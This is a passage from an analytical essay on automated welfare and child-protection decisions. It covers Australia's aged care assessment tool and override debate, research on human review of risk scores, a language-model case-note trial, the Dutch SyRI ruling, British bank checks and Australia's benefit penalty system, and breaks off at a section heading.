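The government has given way in stages. From 29 June 2026, delegates could return a finalised assessment to the assessor for correction, which had previously been impossible. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that, according to the training materials, delegates can see both the original and revised results. Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called the change a workaround.

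It may also tempt an assessor who thinks someone belongs at level 5, but can't say so, to revisit a borderline answer and see whether the level changes. Ontario's caseworkers reportedly used similar workarounds. An open override would at least record what the assessor actually thought.

On 2 July the Senate passed a bill, sponsored by the Coalition, the Greens and Pocock, to restore the override. The bill would let assessors raise a person's level or priority if they believed the tool had underestimated it. It would also require decision notices to explain how the agency had used the tool, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a reassessment. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Labor opposed the bill. Labor controls the lower house, and in late October assessors still had no legal power to change a result.

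The same morning, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, offered an alternative. An assessment organisation could refer a case to the "system governor", the head of the health department, if it thought the tool had failed someone with complex needs. Rae said in SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) that this would apply in a "small number of circumstances".

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation of the assessment system on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the main finding, that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October,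 but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The Ombudsman also noted that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool.

The investigation is strong evidence that the department ran the system badly, but it did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one.

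The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace an algorithm's result with their own decision if the result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to its narrower referral route, which the government expects to open in January 2027. In late November a parliamentary committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government has announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

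### Automating judgement in the disability scheme

Australia is moving towards a similar system for younger disabled people. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme gives people with a permanent disability a budget for support. Healthed describes a shift towards computer-guided planning tools that would generate these budgets after an assessment of each person's needs.

A 2026 bill on the scheme expressly permits automating discretion and evaluative judgement, which Chaney's bill would generally leave to officials. An evaluative judgement applies a broad standard to particular facts. The scheme's law has long required, for instance, that a support be "reasonable and necessary" for the person. A ramp may be necessary for one wheelchair user but useless to another who is about to move house.

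Express permission would deal with one of Robodebt's faults, the lack of a proper legal basis. It would also make it harder for a disabled person to argue in court that a decision was invalid because no official had exercised the judgement the law required. But Parliament can't make a formula fit people better by authorising it. Software can calculate a typical budget for people with similar answers, which may be a good starting point for a planner. To judge whether that budget is reasonable for one person, somebody still has to consider the facts the questions left out.

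### What an override can fix

An override would answer the objection that a formula can't anticipate everyone's circumstances, if the assessor has the authority and time to use it. The assessor has met or spoken to the person and may know, for example, that the person's husband, who does the lifting, is about to have surgery. The January 2027 route gives the final say to the head of a department that has spent a year defending the tool and whose staff will mostly work from a file. That route may help in extreme cases, but it will probably be too slow for many people. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were already waiting an average of 53.5 days for an assessment, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*.

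The Senate's version also has a weakness, because assessors could only raise a result. If they move 5 percent of people up a level and nobody down, the government has to spend more or make others wait longer. This is reasonable if underestimating needs is more dangerous than overestimating them, but supporters should say which of the two they would accept, higher spending or longer waits.

The government could address its concern about inconsistency more easily than it suggests. Assessors could record a reason for every override, and the department could publish override rates by region and diagnosis. If assessors in one state changed 3 percent of results and those in another changed 30 percent, the department would know to examine decisions in those states. At the April hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results.

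An override is a poor remedy if the formula gives nearly everyone too little care. Open Forum suggests that it may give systematically less than experts would. In that case the department would need to correct the formula itself, because an override depends on an assessor who is willing to object, and experiments on officials give mixed evidence on whether they would.

The independent review could find out which problem Australia has by having two clinicians separately assess the same few hundred people without seeing the tool's result. If the clinicians mostly agreed with each other but not with the tool, the formula would be at fault. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the tool, the government's case for consistency would be much stronger, though an assessor would still need a way to report the husband's surgery.

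## Whether human judgement does better, alone or as a check

An override protects people only if officials notice when the software is wrong. If they rarely do, the override mainly lets the government say that a person was in charge. Whether officials notice errors matters to both sides, because those who want to repair the systems rely on human review, and those who want to withdraw them want officials to make the decisions instead.

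Many governments already rely on human review of automated decisions. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes it as the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, from the White House's national framework to state legislation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that people cannot reliably correct algorithms in the way these policies expect. He thinks the policies also do harm, because they make flawed tools look legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who checks it.

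### When officials follow the software

Automation bias, which worried Citron, has an opposite called algorithm aversion. People who have seen a tool make mistakes may start to ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on both. Complicated tasks and time pressure, both common in a benefits office with a long backlog, seem to increase automation bias, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

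Officials may also follow software selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. An officer with good judgement would therefore tend to reject bad advice, but a prejudiced officer would accept advice that confirmed the prejudice and ignore advice that might correct it.

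Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky's courts, where judges received risk scores to help them decide on bail. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely, and the racial gap in incarceration widened after the courts began using them.

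Researchers can't learn from a mock system what officials do when a real family is affected. They need a tool in daily use that they know was giving wrong results, as Allegheny County's child protection tool accidentally was.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses two models. One estimates the probability that the child will be placed in care outside the home, and the other estimates the probability that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory". The screener can still decline to investigate, but needs a supervisor's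 approval.

After the launch, a fault made some database queries return zero even when a family had a record. Screeners therefore saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They studied 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate.

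The screeners responded to the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among cases that belonged in the mandatory category, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose true score was higher, and only about 30 percent of the rest. What investigators found supported these choices. In that range, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families it investigated.

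Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that had the label by mistake. At lower scores, they showed no clear sign of discounting overestimates. This is a bad sign for fraud detection, where innocent claimants bear the consequences of inflated scores.

The study does not prove that screeners spotted errors in the tool. A "wrong" score means one that differed from what the tool should have displayed, and most differences were small. A screener who ignored the tool and read the family's records would also have appeared to correct it, because the true score summarises those records. In fact, screeners investigated the cases that belonged in the mandatory category at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

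For the families, it made little difference whether the screener had corrected the score or ignored it. They benefited because screeners could hear the caller's account and open the original records, which the fault had not changed. HMRC's temporary staff had little besides the travel match to go on when they stopped Child Benefit, and no one reviewed Michigan's automated fraud findings. Allegheny's screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which matters to any agency that expects its reviewers to stay independent for decades.

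### Race and accuracy in Allegheny

Screeners also affected how unequally the county treated Black and white families. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) looks at reports where screeners had a choice, and compares their decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score.

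| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Used alone, the tool would have more than doubled the racial gap, but the screeners prevented that. The gap was still almost the same as before the county adopted the tool, so using it barely reduced racial disparity.

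The hypothetical rule is a slightly unfair test of the tool because it would have investigated more children of both races than the screeners did. But a stricter cut-off would not have removed the racial gap. The mandatory category alone contained 32.5 percent of the Black children and 20.8 percent of the white children, so investigating only that category would have left a gap of nearly 12 points with far fewer investigations.

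The same research shows that a comparison of accuracy can depend on the quality of the data and on which cases are counted. In the first analysis, the tool's decisions were right for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners' for 46.5 percent. The county then supplied data that fixed errors in how the old files identified children, and recommended different rules for which cases to count. In the new analysis the result reversed, with the tool right for 48.4 percent and the screeners for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate.

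Even with perfect data, a decision counted as "right" if it agreed with the outcomes the tool was built to predict, such as placement in care. An investigation can lead to a placement, so the screener's decision affects the outcome used to judge it. Screeners also have other aims, such as deciding whether today's allegation needs a visit. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging screeners this way to judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing".

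Allegheny kept both the scores and the decisions, so researchers could separate the two. *Applied and Filtered* found no such records at Barcelona's public employment agency. Analysts there choose search terms, run them through a private company's software and pick a shortlist for the employer, without documenting their reasons. Women reached shortlists for mid-salary jobs at 79 percent of the rate for men. The auditor could not inspect the analysts' choices or the software's ranking method, and so could not tell how much of that gap came from each. An agency that offers human review as a safeguard should be able to show what its reviewers changed.

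### A randomised trial in Colorado

A better test would measure what happened to the children, using records the agency did not create. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did this with hospital records in one of Colorado's largest counties, which used a similar tool designed by the same group.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through new reports and decided which families to investigate. The teams could see a risk score for randomly chosen households but not for the others, and a household that was reported again stayed in the same group. The score, from 1 to 20, estimated the risk that the county would place the child in foster care within two years. It came almost entirely from past records and took no account of the new allegation. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could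 see it. The trial included 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022.

Without the tool, there were about 17 injury-related hospital admissions for every 100 children during the follow-up. With it, there were about 13, or 21 percent fewer. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about seven times in 100, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of five in 100. Given the standard error, the result is consistent with anything from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

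Grimon and Mills rely more on an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and a change this large would occur by chance about 4.6 times in 100 if there were no effect. The index was 0.46 standard deviations higher among children who entered foster care during the trial than among the others. They chose the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, although other methods gave similar results. They found no clear effect on how often children were reported again or placed in foster care, but the trial was too small to reveal much about placements.

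The teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the tool, and they did not investigate high scorers more often, so they did not get these results by following the score. The county had already investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score within the previous year, and another visit might have added little. As Wang and colleagues also argue, a high risk does not necessarily mean a large benefit from investigating.

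Instead, the teams seem to have become better at choosing among reports on other grounds. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the tool. The teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes since earlier reports. Because the score summed up the family's past, the teams probably had more time to discuss the new allegation. Almost all the measured benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

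This trial is the best evidence for human review with a score, because it measures harm to children directly. It also counts against banning all risk scoring, since teams with the score appear to have protected children better than teams without it. But the trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, which would have been neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate from simulations that the teams with the tool would have done better than the tool by itself.

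The results on race are weaker. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and the tool nearly closed that gap. But the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The tool also seemed to reduce differences in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by at least half, but these reductions were not statistically significant. They had appeared highly significant in an earlier draft because of an error in the statistical software.

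The trial is also part of a research programme led partly by Rhema Vaithianathan, the tool's main designer. I would not dismiss it for that reason, since it was randomised and its outcomes were preregistered. But before relying on its findings elsewhere, I would want a second randomised trial, run by people with no connection to the tool, in a county with more Black families.

A benefits agency could copy some of the conditions that made the tool useful. The teams had information the software lacked and colleagues to argue with, and nobody penalised them for disagreeing with the score. A fraud reviewer who works alone with the same records as the software lacks the first two advantages. The teams also decided only whom to visit, and a separate official decided what to do afterwards. The trial therefore supports using scores to help choose cases for review more than using them to stop payments.

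### A model that missed one child in four

A national model in Latin America performed worse than its headline figure suggested. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), the auditing organisation Eticas describes its audit of the model, which it delivered in March 2020 and which the commissioning institutions never published. The model used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children and produced monthly lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas. It predicted entry into a protection programme that separated children from their families. The developers chose this outcome from the five they tested because the model could predict it best.

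The model scored 0.94 out of a possible 1 for ranking children by risk. But it gave alerts only for the top 5 percent of scores, and those alerts identified 73 percent of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

Both figures can be true because separation is rare. Of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated from their families. The model would flag 5,000 children, including about 220 of the 300. The other 80 would not be flagged, and a caseworker who had heard that the model was "94 percent accurate" might put their files aside. About 4,780 of the flagged children would stay with their families, although some of them might well need help.

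The model was probably worst at finding children with few records. It rated citizens high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom lacked the identity number that linked official files. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, though its developers had excluded that age group from training. A social worker who met these children could learn things that were not in any database, but a list based on the scores would make those meetings less likely.

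Readers cannot check the audit, because Galdon Clavell and Magaard had to keep the country anonymous. Before doing the audit, Eticas had publicly warned that the system might act as a poverty detector. More importantly, the audit does not estimate how many of these children caseworkers would have missed without the model. People miss many too. Grimon and Mills calculate that, in California between 2014 and 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. The model's miss rate is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but it doesn't show that people would do better without it.

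### What Indiana lost with its caseworkers

All of these comparisons judge caseworkers on their predictions, but much of their work in a benefits office is helping people complete a claim. Indiana's automated system illustrates the risk of removing that help. The needier claimants dropped out at renewal, and a forgotten signature could count against an applicant.

A caseworker who knew the claimant could have phoned and asked for the signature. Someone might do that well and still be bad at guessing who will commit fraud. Indiana's experience is therefore weak evidence that people make more accurate decisions than software. It is better evidence that an agency can apply every rule correctly and still leave the people who most need the money without it, because they could not finish the paperwork.

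An agency can keep this help and still let software do the calculations. To find out whether it has kept enough, it should compare how many eligible people complete their claims and renewals before and after it automates. Error rates for decided cases leave out people who gave up.

### Better predictions or more visits

Even an accurate score may be a poor use of money. In a study of children's later lives that Wang and colleagues cite, a complicated model predicted little better than a simple formula. Where this is so, an agency could use the formula and spend the savings on staff.

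Suppose 500 of 10,000 families need help and a county can visit 1,000. Random visits would reach about 50 of the families in need. A simple score might raise that to 200, and an expensive model to 230. The county could instead keep the simple score and pay for 500 more visits. If 8 percent of the next 500 families on the list need help, those visits would reach another 40.

The simple score helps far more than either improvement to it. The choice between the two improvements depends on cost. At $400 a visit, the extra visits cost $200,000 a year, or $5,000 for each additional family in need reached. The expensive model reaches 30 more families than the simple one, so it is better value than extra visits only if it adds less than $150,000 a year to the simple model's cost.

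Visits also achieve little if there is nothing to offer the family afterwards. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that accurate predictions do not necessarily improve services when places such as good foster homes or housing are scarce. However, the Colorado county appears to have reduced harm without making more investigations, so a cheap score can be worth having even when capacity stays the same.

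The argument for spending on capacity applies when the visits offer help. If fraud investigators made the extra 500 visits, most of the visits would burden families who had done nothing wrong, and it might be kinder to spend the money on a more accurate score.

### Language models that read the case file

The tools in these studies calculated a number from fixed fields in a database. Language models can read a doctor's letter or years of case notes, and explain a recommendation in ordinary words. Supporters of automation can reasonably say that this weakens an old objection to software, that it uses only the answers to questions its designers thought to ask. A model could take into account a line in an assessor's notes about a husband's upcoming surgery, which Australia's aged care formula would leave out.

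Moon and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency to test a language model on a task of this kind. The agency's caseworkers write a plan for each family, with activities such as anger management or treatment for addiction. The agency wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 locally to protect the families' privacy and asked it whether each of about 6,000 case notes was relevant to the family's plan. They then compared its answers with their own.

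The model's labels matched the researchers' on 80 percent of notes in the shortest cases and 73 percent in the longest. Its main error was marking irrelevant notes as relevant, which it did for 27 percent of them in short cases and 47 percent in cases lasting roughly eight months to a year. Longer cases often involved courts, new health problems or children living away from home, which the original plan had not covered.

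Llama 3.1 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform, but the reasons for the errors are more useful. Sometimes Llama did not recognise a hospital's initials or a legal form for holding a psychiatric patient, and a better model would probably recognise them or infer their meaning. Llama also mixed up family members because the researchers had removed their names. An agency that ran a model securely on its full records would not have that problem.

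A third difficulty would remain. One plan said that the agency would help separated parents work with a family mediator. No mediator appears to have taken on the job, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up arranging the children's visits between the parents. The researchers had to ask colleagues at the agency whether this counted as progress on the plan. The colleagues explained that managers might say no, because mediation was not the caseworker's job, while others might say yes. A stronger model could argue either side well, but somebody at the agency would still have to decide what a caseworker's job includes, because the notes do not contain the answer.

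Benefit law has similar questions. Whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment depends partly on the facts and partly on how lenient the agency wants to be. A language model may soon be better than a tired official at finding the facts in a long file. That would be a good reason to let it prepare the case, much as the Colorado score summarised a family's history so the team could concentrate on what was new.

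A language model's explanations could make human review better or worse. Allegheny's tool showed screeners only a score, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if screeners had seen those facts, they might have noticed the zeros and discovered the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. That risk is probably greater with a fluent two-page summary from a language model, which gives a busy official less reason to read the file.

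An agency could test this on closed benefit cases before using a model on live ones. It could give the same files to officials alone, to a language model alone, and to officials with the model's summary, and have independent experts decide the right answers. It should plant mistakes in some summaries to see whether officials catch them. Some files should lack a fact that decides the case, such as why a claimant missed an appointment. The right response to those files is to phone the claimant, so refusing the claim from the file alone should count as a failure, whether the decision comes from an official or a model.

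## Monitoring claimants' data and conduct

Even if a benefits agency never raised a false debt or accused an honest claimant, some critics would still object to it searching everyone's bank accounts or stopping a person's money over a missed appointment. Zajko, for instance, objects to the intrusion itself.

Agencies monitor claimants in two ways. They search records for signs that a payment is wrong, which most claimants never notice. They also set tasks, track whether claimants complete them and stop payments to those who don't, which affects how claimants spend their week. A record search can be right or wrong about a fact, such as whether someone has £20,000 in savings, but an agency could track tasks accurately even if the tasks were pointless.

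### Linked records in poor Dutch neighbourhoods

SyRI, whose Dutch name means "system risk indication", let municipalities, the tax authority and several benefit agencies combine their records on the people in a neighbourhood and look for signs of fraud. The legislation covered 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, property, education, debts, benefits and permits. The Council of State warned in 2014 that there was "hardly any personal data that cannot be processed" (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*). Parliament passed the legislation without a debate.

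Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, describe how a SyRI search worked. The participating bodies sent their files to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names and addresses with codes. The bureau compared the combined file with a list of risk indicators, then turned the codes of suspicious cases back into names. The Ministry of Social Affairs examined those cases and removed any it thought were false positives. The body that had asked for the search still had to investigate the rest before it could penalise anyone.

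The government published only a few of the indicators. One was a bank balance that rose sharply within a year, which might mean hidden assets. Another was low water use, which might mean that someone who claimed the higher rate for single people was living with a partner elsewhere. As Vervloesem points out, it might also mean a broken meter or a frugal household. The ministry kept the full list secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it, though investigators had used water records for years, so people could already expect that check.

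Officials used SyRI mainly in low-income neighbourhoods. Alston told the court that this was like sending inspectors to knock on every door in one area while leaving better-off areas alone. SyRI also seems to have achieved little. Five municipalities asked for searches in the first five years, and Vervloesem reports that only two of the projects went ahead. A Dutch newspaper found in 2019 that none had uncovered new fraud.

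### What the Hague court decided

Civil rights organisations and a trade union sued the state, and in February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference has a legal basis, serves a legitimate purpose and is "necessary in a democratic society".

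The judges regarded social security as one of the pillars of Dutch society and accepted that it made sense for the state to use new technology against fraud. But they found no "fair balance" between the benefits of SyRI and the intrusion. Nobody outside the government could check the risk indicators or the algorithm, and the state did not explain them even to the court. The state had no duty to tell people that it had searched their data or flagged them. Agencies could use almost any kind of personal data, although European data protection law requires them to collect it for a specific purpose and take no more than they need. The court also saw a risk that the system would link poverty or an immigrant background with fraud, particularly because officials had used it only in "problem districts".

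The court reviewed the legislation itself, so the claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anybody. This supports the view that surveillance can wrong people even when it makes no mistakes, but only partly, because the judges objected mostly to the fact that nobody could verify the system. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a court might approve a similar system if the government were more open about it.

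The ruling was narrow in other ways too. It came from a court of first instance and applied only to SyRI, so it did not affect municipal fraud scores such as Rotterdam's. The judges did not decide whether SyRI made automated decisions as European data protection law defines them. The government did not appeal, but within three months it introduced a bill on wider data sharing, which critics called "Super SyRI".

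### Bank accounts in Britain

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) send banks an "Eligibility Verification Notice". The bank then searches its own records for accounts that receive a benefit and seem to break one of that benefit's rules. The purpose under section 78 of the Act is to help with "identifying incorrect payments of a relevant benefit", as quoted by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG).

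Particle News' *DWP publishes code setting rules for bank checks on benefits* lists what a bank may send DWP: the account's sort code and number, the holder's name and date of birth, and which indicator the account met. The indicators include a balance above £16,000, which normally rules out Universal Credit; a balance between £6,000 and £16,000, which reduces the payment; and consistent use of the account abroad. Banks may not send transactions or details of spending.

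This is much less intrusive than SyRI, and the rules are mostly public, but it will cover far more people. Greenwood told the MP Andrew Snowden on 2 November 2026 that DWP expects to reach nearly everyone on Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. The Act excludes the State Pension, and DWP needs Parliament's approval to add any other benefit.

A match does not prove that a payment is wrong. A claimant may be managing a disabled brother's money, or may have received compensation that the savings rules ignore. The code of practice therefore treats a match as a reason for further checks and forbids automatic decisions based on it. Even so, if banks searched the accounts of 6 million people who were being paid correctly and wrongly reported 1 percent of them, 60,000 people would have to explain their savings. HMRC's use of travel records for Child Benefit showed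 how much it matters whether the agency keeps paying people while they reply.

The consequences of ignoring the safeguards are less clear. Under DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), breaking the code does not in itself make anyone liable, though the code is admissible as evidence. Few people influenced the code, as DWP's *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act* records 12 relevant responses on bank notices, and the department did not consider comments that disagreed with the Act itself.

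By early November 2026 DWP had issued the first notice and begun a "test and learn" period with a small number of institutions. Greenwood would not name the bank or give the date. She argued that the details could help fraudsters avoid the checks and could harm the banks' commercial interests. The Dutch government had also cited fraudsters to defend SyRI's secrecy, but Britain has at least published examples of what the banks look for.

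It then became unclear whether the checks would continue. Lynch (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, that the chancellor, John Healey, had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. On the same day, Greenwood told Parliament that the bank notices were still in their test phase. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) still explained them to claimants as current policy. Healey may have dropped a separate plan for new applicants, since the notices concern benefits that DWP is already paying.

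### Pooled benefit records in the United States

American states run SNAP and Medicaid and hold most of their records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove "information silos" and seek unfettered access to data from every state programme that receives federal money. In May the Department of Agriculture asked states for the names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers of people who had applied for or received SNAP since January 2020.

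The department said it needed the data to find fraud and waste. It doesn't need a national file to estimate the error rate, because states already audit a representative sample. A national file could help find people who claim benefits in two states at once, but Congress had already ordered a system for this, the National Accuracy Clearinghouse. It compares scrambled identifiers instead of names.

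About twenty states sued over the SNAP demand. In October 2025 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, blocked the department from enforcing it against them while the case continued, because the demand probably broke SNAP law's limits on who may receive the data. Many other states had already complied.

In June 2025 federal health officials gave the Department of Homeland Security the records of Medicaid patients in several states, including their addresses and immigration status. States sued again, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria stopped immigration officials from using the data from those states. In December he changed his order to let health officials share basic details such as addresses, but not medical information. The Supreme Court had meanwhile allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, to see Social Security records while another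 case continued.

These orders were all temporary, and the two California rulings depended mainly on what particular laws let agencies share. None established a general right like the one the Hague court applied. The Medicaid case also shows most clearly how accurate data can harm people. A mother gives her correct address so that her child can see a doctor, and another department uses it to find and deport the child's father, which correcting errors in the database would only make easier.

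### Demerits and suspensions in Australia

Since 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has monitored what unemployed people do and penalised those who fail to complete their "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private employment firms, which the government calls providers, set these tasks for most people. The rest report their activities online. According to SBS's *Australia's major employment services shake-up*, the standard target is 100 points per reporting period, earned through job applications, interviews and other activities.

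If someone misses a task and the provider does not accept the reason, the person gets a demerit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out how the penalties increase:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Third demerit | The provider interviews the person about whether they can manage the tasks |
| Fifth demerit | Services Australia checks again, and anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone" |
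| First failure in the Penalty Zone | Loss of one week's payment |
| Second failure | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Third failure | Cancellation, a four-week wait and a new application |

Payments can also stop before anyone has decided on a penalty. In the earlier stages, a person has five business days to give a valid reason or do what the provider asks before the suspension starts. In the Penalty Zone, the system suspends the payment immediately. The person may get the money later, but it may not arrive before rent is due.

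### When the law changed and the software didn't

Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for a third failure in the Penalty Zone had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. For example, they could choose not to cancel the payment of someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

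Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that they had no reasonable excuse. The officials didn't consider the new question either. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had drafted the amendment itself, but its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment required. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled.

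The software was accurate in one sense, because it applied the old rule correctly. Involving an official did not help, because the official decided only whether the excuse was good enough. Parliament had foreseen some of the danger and ordered DEWR's most senior official to issue a set of safeguards for people who use digital employment services. This Digital Protections Framework still did not exist more than three years later.

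Deloitte was even more critical in a June 2025 review. It could not give any assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions, and found that repeated changes had made the software increasingly unstable.

The 964 cases involve only one of the powers to cancel payments. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that officials unlawfully cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*). The Ombudsman knew of concerns about another cancellation power but did not investigate it, so the 310,000 figure remains an estimate by an organisation that campaigns for claimants.

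### The Ombudsman's second report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined the decisions that had put people at risk of having their payments cancelled. First Nations people were 46 percent of those who unlawfully lost their payments, but 16 percent of the people using the employment service. Nearly a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness.

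Providers had often set tasks that people could not do. In three months of 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people who were close to the Penalty Zone and found that 51 percent could not meet their requirements. In most of these cases, the person had given the agency new information, and people who could explain their circumstances to a stranger did better.

Services Australia also overturned about 4,900 (27 percent) of the 18,170 failures it investigated in the Penalty Zone. Common reasons included illness, a family crisis and confusion about the date or place of an appointment. Because suspension in the Penalty Zone is immediate, the system had probably cut off payment in most of these cases before anyone at the agency heard the explanation. The Ombudsman recommended giving people in the Penalty Zone five days to respond as well.

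The compensation process repeated some of the same problems. DEWR first used its own files to decide who would have kept their payments under the correct law. People then had to prove any further losses, such as the cost of a loan, from events up to three years earlier. The Ombudsman found this approach unfair because the agencies had made the error. By December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,450 each on average.

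### Penalties return in 2026

In May 2026 the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, announced a A$312 million reform. It would create three levels of service, from an online service for people who need little help to intensive support for those furthest from work, and tailor obligations more closely to each person. She said jobseekers and providers had described many of the current tasks as "a meaningless grab bag of busy activities". The obligations would remain, but the Australian Labor Party's *Ending one-size-fits-all employment services* says they will become "more purposeful" and that a new Employment Goal Plan will replace the Job Plan. The government took submissions on the design until 31 July.

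Rishworth's description supports the objection to steering people's conduct better than any error rate could. If a task doesn't help someone find work, recording it perfectly and penalising every failure only punishes people. British evidence also raises doubts about the penalties. In *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023), DWP found that Universal Credit claimants who lost money through a sanction moved into work more slowly and earned less when they did. The threat of a sanction might still make other people look harder for work, which a study of people already sanctioned cannot measure.

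DEWR is restoring the Australian penalties in stages. In August, its secretary promised to resume each power only when he was satisfied that the software and the decisions complied with the law (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). DEWR reports that two powers returned on 26 October. Officials can again suspend payments when someone refuses suitable work, and cancel them when someone with a suspended payment does not re-engage within four weeks. The department expects to restore the remaining powers, including the one used for the 964 unlawful cancellations, in early 2027 with more human involvement. It consulted on a draft of the Digital Protections Framework in September but had not yet adopted it.

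Five advocacy bodies on the department's reference group, including the Antipoverty Centre, oppose the restart and want the framework abolished. They note that officials had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules that were returning. People who wanted to challenge a penalty routinely waited over three hours on the phone. Suspensions had continued throughout the pause, and in August 2025 the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) said that hundreds of thousands of people were still having their payments suspended each quarter. A safeguard that applies only to cancellations would do little for people whose payments are suspended.

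### Recording home care visits

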